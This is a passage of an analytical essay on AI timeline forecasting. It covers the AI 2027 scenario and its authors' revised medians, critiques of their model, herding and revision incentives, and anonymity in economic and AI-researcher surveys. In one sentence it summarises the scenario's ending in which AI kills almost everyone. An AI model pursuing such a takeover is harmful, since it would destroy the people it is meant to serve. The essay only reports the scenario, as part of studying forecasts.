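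Greenblatt's incentives make his scepticism more credible. A safety researcher might gain from making disaster sound imminent, yet he argued for a later date than the company did. He still considered powerful AI more likely than not within ten years and thought society was badly underprepared for it.

As of early December 2026, the prediction is still unresolved. In its October filing, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. According to Rijo, it added on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This suggests that AI has sped up research more than Greenblatt expected, since he forecast that engineers would work only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He based his 6% on the evidence available in late 2025, and wrote then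 that he would raise it to about 15% if progress by June 2026 matched the faster schedule.

Even so, Anthropic has not announced powerful AI. Accelerating AI research is a lower bar than outperforming Nobel prize winners in most fields. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of the business plan in the October filing, which implies that Anthropic had not fully achieved it by then. The company also has a legal reason to tell investors early about anything that might trigger extra safety requirements, so "may imminently" is not necessarily what it considers most likely.

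The outcome will be stronger evidence about the forecasters if Anthropic turns out to be right. If powerful AI arrives on time, the result will favour a forecast of 50% over Greenblatt's 6% by about 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Greenblatt's forecast by less than 2 to 1, because a forecaster who says 50% expects to be wrong half the time. Greenblatt's deadline is more than seven months after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company will have raised its money well before anyone can settle the question.

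## The AI 2027 scenario and its revised dates

The schedule Greenblatt compressed comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about how AI might develop. In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and take over programming at the leading company in early 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control.

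The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. His co-author Eli Lifland, who ranks first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, did much of the work on its dates. Both have kept publishing forecasts since the scenario came out on April 3, 2025, so readers can follow how their dates have changed.

### A title earlier than the authors' medians

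When Kokotajlo began the project, his median year for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and the date "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th percentile fast scenario, which means about a 20% chance that AI develops at least that quickly.

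The modal year came before the medians because, in 2025, AGI could arrive at most two years before 2027 but many decades after it. These invented forecasts have the same medians as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's:

| AGI arrives in | Median of 2028 | Median of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 15% | 9% |
| 2027 | 22% | 13% |
| 2028 | 18% | 11% |
| 2029 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 7% | 7% |
| 2031 | 5% | 6% |
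| 2032 or later | 23% | 45% |

Both forecasters consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and both could honestly set a story in that year. But the first gives a 63% chance that AGI will arrive after 2027, and the second gives 78%.

Lifland's real forecasts are even more lopsided. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), he gave AI a 10% chance of automating programming by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

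The scenario's title gave only one date. The subtitle of Alexander's post was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the authors didn't add a note about their medians to the scenario's own web page until November 22, 2025. Some critics thought they were arguing against people who expected AGI in 2027. In a reply to *my ai predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors pointed out that everyone on the team had longer timelines than that.

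### Attention now and credibility later

By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Lifland says the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. He thinks the name "AI 2027" was one reason so many readers focused on the date. Many of them learned that AI might develop quickly, which he considers a good result, but some fixed on the exact year.

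Critics complained that the title attracted attention but would damage credibility later. If 2027 passes uneventfully, other people who warn about AI may also lose credibility, although they had no say in the title. A defender answered that nobody will mind the title if AI has transformed a great deal by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would look no better if it hasn't. This answer gives too little weight to readers who will just check whether the story came true on time.

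Kokotajlo replied that the team had chosen the name with the help of a survey. He had first preferred "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 Looks Like", a successful set of predictions he published in 2021. After discussions, he came to think that the title should be short and include "27". In hindsight, he would have preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

In the publicity model, forecasters attract attention by publishing numbers they don't believe. "AI 2027" could attract attention through the choice of which of its authors' beliefs to put in the title. The year wasn't chosen for publicity, because it was Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. But once the medians had moved, keeping 2027 in the title gave readers an earlier date than either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median.

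### A curve that reaches infinity

The authors also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The data came from METR, which evaluates AI models.

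In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model. In one of its curves, AI's time horizon starts at 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Together, all the doublings take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it is at first, even if the AI can only do tasks lasting a billionth of a second. According to titotal, the authors had little evidence for this curve, chose the 10% by intuition and made no allowance for being wrong about it. Lifland told AXRP that he had given accelerating curves a weight of about 45%.

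The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a graph that misrepresented their model. They used some of the criticisms in building its replacement, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. But they defended the accelerating curve, arguing that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. That is a reasonable argument that growth must accelerate at some point, but it doesn't show when. Lifland himself calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations.

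Lifland describes the model as mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning, added after they had written much of the story, so it wasn't the original source of the 2027 date. The mistakes therefore weakened the published case for 2027, but they don't explain why Kokotajlo believed in that date. In July 2025, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

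### Later dates and the reported retreat

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
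| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January 2026, news outlets reported a much longer delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and to reach superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* gave the same dates.

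The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old modal year with the output of a new model run on median settings. Several had also taken figures based on Lifland's settings, which the project's website showed by default, and attributed them to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, but a reader comparing 2027 with 2034 would think it had moved by seven. The project conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo both still had a modal year of about 2028 or 2029.

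The story was repeated even after it had been corrected. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034 that January. The article got both medians wrong, and since January he had twice published forecasts with earlier dates.

### Grading their own predictions

The scenario contained many predictions for 2025 that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events the scenario set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

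Some predictions were too cautious. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a forecast of $18 billion. Others were much too bold. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate of overall progress to about 75% of the predicted pace, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%.

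People who grade themselves can choose a flattering method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, although averaging over individual predictions would have given them 75%. Their result for time horizons also depended on what they compared it with. AI's progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of their original model, but only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph they had shown the public. They disclosed both figures and published their calculations, so a stricter grader can redo them.

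### Earlier dates in 2026

From April 2026, the authors' updates concentrated on a different milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. These are the medians:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
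| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in programming. Kokotajlo now thought AI's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, so part of the revision came from his new judgment of what an Automated Coder would need.

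The largest change came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the original scenario.

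All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The authors gave probabilities of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

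The new evidence was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. To update the forecast, the authors kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. But a model that gave the present such a low probability may also be wrong about what comes next, and they hadn't established why it failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

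Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind (*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also distrusts large self-reported gains in productivity. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of staff, which by his calculation implies that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

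Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR studied progress in AI research, which shows little about whether automated research would soon produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field. This objection weakens the forecast about white-collar work more than the one about AI researchers.

### Why honest revisions should be unpredictable

An honest forecaster shouldn't know in which direction the next revision will go. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2030, and next month's experiment will either raise this to 70% or lower it to 30%. If the two results are equally likely, her expected probability next month is still 50%. But if she thinks there is a 75% chance of the result that raises it, the expected probability is 60%, and she should already be saying 60%. In general:

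probability now = average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is

Forecasters who can foresee their own revisions are therefore withholding or neglecting something they know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, criticizes the reaction to METR's report on similar grounds. He agrees that people should expect AI sooner, but thinks many should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress.

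In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes an error of this type in her own forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for the best model had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The estimate was very imprecise, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Still, a forecaster who repeatedly errs in the same direction should correct for it.

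Between 2018 and January 2026, Kokotajlo changed his AGI median eight times. The first four changes moved it earlier, from 2070 to 2027, and the next four moved it later. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, eight changes would include at most one reversal only about 6% of the time. This rough test hints that he adjusted too slowly, but Lifland reconstructed some of the early medians from statements about slightly different events.

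Medians also don't have to follow the rule for probabilities. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the first forecaster in the table of invented forecasts has to discard the 37% assigned to earlier years, which moves the median two years later, to 2030, without any other news. This effect can explain only a small part of Kokotajlo's move between April 2025 and January 2026, because he gave AGI little chance of arriving in those months.

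The larger difficulty is that AGI is a single event. If AGI is close, an honest forecaster who starts with a late date will have to move that date earlier repeatedly as evidence accumulates. Repeated revisions in the same direction cancel out across many unrelated questions, but they can't when there is only one question.

Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If Tadepalli and Mowshowitz are right, many of the next revisions should be towards later dates.

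### Herding or learning

In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was 2060. He discounted shorter timelines because he thought people who expected transformative AI soon were more likely to go into AI and AI safety. His AGI median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He doesn't remember exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it was partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines.

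This isn't herding if he published what he had come to believe. But an honest forecaster can still give too much weight to colleagues who all rely on the same evidence. Suppose Lifland's own evidence pointed to 2038, and he met ten colleagues who all expected AGI in 2030 because they had seen the same graph. If he counted the graph once and gave it the same weight as his own evidence, he would settle on 2034. If he gave each colleague's forecast as much weight as his own evidence, he would move to about 2031.

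He did have a reason to trust such people more than he had in 2021. In 2022 he acknowledged that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, one of them in mathematics, so people who had expected faster progress deserved some credit. But the selection effect remained, and since he can't recall which arguments moved him, nobody can now tell how much evidence changed his mind and how much social influence did.

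Kokotajlo's August forecast shows more clearly what deference can do, because he recorded it. One of the methods Lifland and colleagues used in that update starts from how much AI speeds up programmers:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times as fast. To get there, the added speed would have to double about 4.2 times, from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which gives a date in November 2027. But he used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgment, which moved the date to May 2028.

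Because Kokotajlo disclosed this deference, readers who disagree with it can remove its effect from his date. Deferring can be a good way to learn from people with different evidence, but if Lifland also gives weight to Kokotajlo's opinion, each will partly be counting his own view twice.

FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company that helped with the original timelines, predicted a later date for a superhuman coder than the other forecasters did. Its *AI 2027 Update* describes the scenario's authors moving towards FutureSearch's forecast during 2025 and away from it again in early 2026. The update moves its own author's forecast only from 2032 to 2031. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had mainly wanted to agree with FutureSearch, they would probably have stayed closer to its forecast.

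People can also change their minds at the same time because they have read the same report. Two days after the November update, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that he had moved strongly towards shorter timelines. But he moved only moderately towards expecting AI progress to keep accelerating once AI research is automated, and he considered separately what METR's report implied for each stage of that process. He therefore seems to have been learning from the report more than copying other forecasters. If METR overestimated the acceleration, though, his forecast and the scenario's will contain the same error.

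### The price of changing one's mind

Forecasters who want to look well informed may avoid revisions, because a new date suggests that the old one rested on poor information. A regular schedule should make revisions less embarrassing, because readers come to expect new forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were tentatively planning to update every quarter, and reminded readers that they had promised to update "in both directions".

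This probably helps most with people who read the updates themselves. The press treated the January revision as a defeat, although it was smaller than reported. Both authors had already moved their medians later by years when they announced the schedule, so it's also unclear how much the schedule affected them.

Frequent revisions make it easier to claim success afterwards. Since 2022, Kokotajlo has given median forecasts for the arrival of AGI of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, so if AGI arrives in any of those years, he could point to a correct forecast. A fair assessment would score all of his forecasts and weight each by how long he held it.

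It would also have to account for the conditions attached to the forecasts. In August 2026, the authors clarified that their forecasts assume companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for developers to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work. If developers do so, that assumption will not hold, and nobody will be able to test whether 2027 was the right date.

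## Anonymous forecasts at the Federal Reserve and among AI researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast under their own names, so anyone can see when they change their minds. Some surveys instead publish forecasts without names, so readers can't tell who made which one. Anonymous forecasters may still know exactly what everyone else predicts, unlike forecasters on Estimize when it hid the consensus.

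If forecasters herd to protect a reputation or exaggerate to win a prize, anonymity should reduce both distortions, because a forecast that can't be traced to anyone can't embarrass its forecaster or make them famous. The best evidence comes from an American survey that has kept forecasters' names separate from their forecasts for more than fifty years, and from a committee whose members suddenly learned that the public would read their private discussions.

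### Forecasts under code numbers

The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, has run it since 1990. Each quarter, about 40 economists from banks, consultancies and other firms forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The bank publishes each economist's forecasts under a code number, so researchers can follow the same person's forecasts for years without knowing who made them. It also prints a list of recent participants and their employers, but the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out any exception to the forecasts' anonymity. The early surveys had no such list. The organisers added it at the suggestion of several participants, who presumably wanted some credit for taking part.

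Dean Croushore, who helped restart the survey in 1990, set out the case for anonymity in *Introducing* (Croushore 1993). He explains that anonymity lets economists report what they believe about interest rates even if it contradicts their firm's official position. They can also make an extreme forecast without feeling pressure to conform. But they can't claim credit for good forecasts, and nobody can hold them accountable for bad ones. Some economists therefore expected anonymous forecasts to be less accurate.

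Academics have since pressed the bank to release the names. Croushore and Stark (2019), in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, say the organisers "fought hard" against these requests, mainly because of Lamont's evidence that economists in the *Business Week* survey made extreme forecasts for publicity. In 1997 Tom Stark applied Lamont's method to the anonymous survey and found no sign of such behaviour. He and Croushore infer that the two groups of forecasters faced different incentives.

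Anonymity may not be the reason for the difference, though. Mitchell and Pearce looked for Lamont's main pattern, that forecasters make bolder forecasts as they age, in the *Wall Street Journal* survey, which prints names, and didn't find it either. They also cite Pons-Novell's study of the Livingston survey, which doesn't identify its forecasters. The study found differences between types of employer like those in the Blue Chip data, but no effect of age. So the age pattern can be missing even when forecasters are named, and the employer differences can appear when they aren't, although economists attribute both to publicity.

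### Why anonymous forecasts are more spread out

Hiding Ana's and Ben's names should widen the gap between their dates if they had been herding, and narrow it if they had been exaggerating. The *Business Week* forecasters seemed to exaggerate, so anonymous forecasts of the same economy should be closer together than theirs.

Marinovic and colleagues found, to the contrary, that forecasts in the anonymous survey were even more dispersed than in the named one, which might mean that anonymous economists exaggerate more. They offer two reasons why anonymity might not produce honest forecasts. People in the industry told them that forecasters often send anonymous surveys figures they already prepared for publication, since making new ones takes effort and brings no reward. Forecasters may also worry that the survey's editor, who knows their names, would notice if their anonymous forecasts differed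 from their public ones.

When the European Central Bank asked the members of its own anonymous survey, more than 90% said in 2008 that they submitted their latest available forecast instead of preparing a new one, and more than 80% said so in 2013 (Gemmi and Valchev 2023, *Biased Surveys*). If American forecasters do the same, any distortions in their public forecasts are also in their anonymous ones. But reuse alone would make the two surveys equally dispersed, so the extra dispersion must have another cause, such as different members or different dates.

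Gemmi and Valchev tested for a wish to stand out by looking at how the anonymous forecasters respond to information that everyone has. Someone competing for a prize should give that information too little weight. The public information in their main test is the survey's previous average. It is news to a forecaster only as far as it differs from that person's own previous forecast, so they estimated this equation:

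error = a + b × (own revision) + c × (previous average − own previous forecast)

The error is the outcome minus the new forecast. If forecasters used all their information well, b and c would both be zero. For growth in national output three quarters ahead, b was −0.34 and c was 0.57. Suppose two economists raise their forecasts by the same amount, but one started at the previous average and the other started a point below it. The second economist's error will on average be 0.57 points higher than the first's, so the second should have moved further towards the average.

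At that horizon, c was positive for all 15 economic variables. Broer and Kohlhas had found in the same survey that forecasters reacted too strongly to the previous average for some variables and too weakly for others. Gemmi and Valchev reply that Broer and Kohlhas did not subtract what each forecaster had already predicted from the average, and that this can reverse the sign of the result.

Overconfidence could also produce this pattern, so Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on forecasts by Federal Reserve staff. These forecasts are for internal use and stay confidential for five years, so the staff have little reason to make them stand out. For most variables, the staff's forecasts showed neither bias.

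That comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because there is only one staff forecast at a time, which makes the estimates imprecise. For real growth, the 95% range for c runs from about −0.13 to 0.57, which only just reaches the value for the private forecasters. For growth before adjusting for inflation, the range excludes the private forecasters' value of 0.75. Gemmi and Valchev name government spending as the only exception among the staff forecasts, but they also report a value of 1.11 for the staff's consumer price forecasts, higher than for any variable in the survey. The staff also pool what they know as a team, which might remove overconfidence as well as rivalry.

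Gemmi and Valchev's other evidence is that forecasters neglected the survey's previous average more than newly published economic data. Forecasters would do this if they wanted to differ from rivals, but also if they underrated what other people know, which is Broer and Kohlhas's explanation.

If the whole pattern is strategic, the survey misrepresents what economists believe. In the model that Gemmi and Valchev fitted to the growth forecasts, honest forecasts would be less than half as dispersed as the published ones (0.41 against 0.92). Their average would also be less accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.14 instead of 0.78. As in Ana's contest, exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate but adds private information to the average.

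### When the Federal Reserve's discussions became public

Anonymous surveys differ from named ones in who takes part and when, as well as in secrecy. A better test would change only the secrecy. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, came close to this in 1993. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The committee soon agreed to publish all transcripts, past and future, five years after each meeting.

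Greenspan had warned Congress that the committee could not work well if members feared that the public would read their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared what members said before and after the change, using meetings from 1989 to 1997, at which Greenspan proposed an interest rate and then asked for the others' views. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with his proposal, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, according to Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). A 2004 draft of the paper found the same for the committee's statement on which way rates were likely to move next.

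Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimate the size of the effect using data from a longer period in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. They coded 5,570 recommendations by 102 members at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and counted a member as disagreeing if their preferred rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points afterwards, while the regional presidents' rate fell by only about 4 points.

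Members may have kept disagreeing outside the meetings. One Naked Capitalism reader, who sat on a township's board of supervisors, described "the work around" as settling the matter beforehand by telephone. The Fed's meetings did become more formal. In a VoxEU column, Meade and Stasavage note that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993, and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

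The economy also changed in the 1990s, and people may disagree less when it is stable. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) accounted for this in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newer members more because they have more of their reputation still to build, whereas economic changes affect everyone. The researchers used software to sort the transcripts' words into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately.

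In the first part of the meeting, members discuss the state of the economy and can prepare in advance. Once the transcripts were going to be public, newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in this part than before, relative to experienced members. In the second part, members debate what to do and have to respond to each other. Newer members interrupted less there, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity therefore seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

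To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members talked about later. Newer members gained influence after the change, especially over Greenspan. This suggests that their remarks contained more information than before, despite their conformity. But influence doesn't measure accuracy, and other members might also have taken up a newcomer's topics because a well-prepared speech is easier to answer.

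Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how publicity affected the quality of the recommendations. In their model, members want to look competent and unbiased. Publicity made members hide their usual leanings, so governors, who generally preferred lower rates than the presidents did, moved closer to the presidents' position. By this estimate, publicity improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, and on balance it helped. The result depends heavily on the model, in which the researchers inferred the correct policy from economic conditions and the members' own recommendations, without checking what each policy led to.

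Naming people can reduce one bias while introducing another. Publicity may have given the regional presidents a new reason to consider opinion in their own regions. Before 1993, there was no statistically significant link between a region's unemployment relative to the country and the rates its president favoured. After 1993, presidents from regions with relatively high unemployment were more inclined to favour lower rates. The typical president's recommendation ranged from 0.14 percentage points above the committee's chosen rate at the lowest relative unemployment in the data to 0.14 points below it at the highest.

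Unlike respondents to the anonymous survey, committee members always knew who had said what, and they spoke after hearing the chairman's view. The change let outsiders see this too, but only after five years. Its effects are therefore evidence about public reputation, but they are weak evidence of how fear of colleagues' disapproval affects a forecaster.

### Public dates and survey dates for AI

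A researcher who publishes an AI timeline is in a similar position to a Federal Reserve committee member after 1993, while one who answers a survey is usually anonymous. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives five reasons to expect published timelines to be shorter than those given in surveys.

People tend to publish views that they think others don't hold, since there is little reason to write a book about something obvious. This favours both very early and very late dates. Early dates are also more alarming, so people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to publish their work. People who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, whose predictions attract attention.

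The other two reasons concern how people collect predictions. In a well-known bet, Ray Kurzweil said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Mitchell Kapor said none would. One collection of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. Predictions of later AI can also be left out without any mistake by the collector. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. The ten expected dates average 2050, but the five in print average 2025.

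Everyone in this example is honest. Most of AI Impacts' reasons would also make public dates too early without any misreporting, because they concern who speaks and what gets recorded. Surveys should be less biased because they ask everyone the same question and take little effort to answer, and because most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions. Anonymity also helps, because someone who wants to be known for a particular view gains little by answering an anonymous survey.

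AI Impacts gives a "very rough estimate" that the median predicted date in public statements is less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys. This compares different people, so it can't show how much earlier the same person's date would be in public than in a survey. It also doesn't separate the effect of anonymity from the effects of other differences between a survey and a book. If optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, the dates in surveys of AI researchers will also be too early, and the comparison will miss that part of the bias.

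A similar comparison today would give a larger gap. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were about 16 and 12 years earlier than the 2047 median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But the survey was more than two years old by then, and it used a different definition.

### What a large survey can miss

Katja Grace and colleagues published that survey as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and 2,778 answered, about 15% of those they could reach. The survey is far broader than a collection of essays, but the result could easily have been different if everyone had answered. Suppose half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but only 40% of the nonrespondents did. Then 41.5% of all the researchers would expect it by 2047, and the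 median date would be later.

Promising anonymity may persuade more people to answer a survey, but it doesn't reveal what non-respondents believe. They might ignore the survey because they are busy, think the question is silly, or find AI timelines uninteresting. Only the last two reasons are likely to be related to the date they would have given.

Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same event in different ways can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the gap that AI Impacts estimated. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance. A forecaster with a settled view would give matching answers to both. So when a public forecast is ten years earlier than a survey forecast, the difference may come from the question rather than the audience.

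Large shifts over time also suggest that many researchers don't hold their answers firmly. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart. Economists in the Philadelphia survey forecast for a living and usually have a figure ready. Most AI researchers don't, so they may answer an anonymous survey with a quick guess. If the committee's newer members prepared more carefully because the public would read their words, AI researchers might also think harder about a forecast published under their names.

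### Misjudging what colleagues believe

If experts keep some of their views to themselves, their colleagues should misjudge what the group thinks. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) provides a small test of this. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants gave the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of others with the same kind of expertise. Part of their pay depended on the accuracy of these guesses.

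| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their group by 18 percentage points (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from saying that digital minds could arrive soon, which makes the view seem rarer than it is. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds early, and that participants didn't allow enough for this.

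Silence and selection can produce the same numbers. Suppose a field has 100 experts, each of whom thinks early digital minds either likely or unlikely:

| | Silence | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who think it likely | 50 | 33 |
| How many of them say so in public | Half | All |
| Share of public statements that call it likely | 33% | 33% |
| How readily they join the survey | As readily as others | Twice as readily |
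| Share of survey answers that call it likely | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, an expert who listens to colleagues will guess a third, and the survey will find a half. If the cause is silence, the survey is right and the public debate is misleading, but the reverse is true if the cause is selection.

Selection has somewhat better support. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and professional contacts interested in digital minds, and acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who consider the subject important. They recommend a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050. The AI experts in the smaller survey gave a 50% chance by 2040, even though Caviola and Saad used a stricter definition that counted only systems with at least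 roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The respondents' guess of 32% for their colleagues may have been reasonable for the field as a whole.

The other groups' answers don't suggest a general reluctance to forecast early digital minds. The philosophers and other academics guessed their peers' views almost exactly, and the professional forecasters overestimated their peers' confidence, though there were only seven of them. The reluctance could still be specific to AI researchers, who might fear ridicule for talking about conscious machines. Alternatively, the experts may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't.

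Even if silence explains the whole gap, researchers may not be as silent about AGI. Machine consciousness is a more awkward subject for them than machine ability, on which several company leaders have published early dates. If researchers do hide early dates for AGI, this would work against the biases AI Impacts describes, so published dates could be too early or too late overall.

### What is lost without names

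Anonymity protects people who would otherwise fear standing out, such as a researcher whose forecast contradicts their employer's. It also removes most of the personal fame that a surprising forecast can bring. But forecasters may still want to influence the published result. A company employee who gains when investors expect AGI soon could anonymously give an early date. In a survey of 40 people, moving one date by 20 years would change the average by six months. The organiser can limit the effect of a single answer by publishing the median, but this doesn't help much if many respondents skew their answers in the same direction.

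Anonymous forecasters are neither credited for being right nor blamed for being wrong. Code numbers partly solve this problem, because researchers can see that the same person has forecast inflation well for ten years. They help much less with AGI, for which no forecaster has a track record. Expert panels that also score answers to short-range questions can provide some evidence of skill, but that skill may not carry over to forecasts of distant events.

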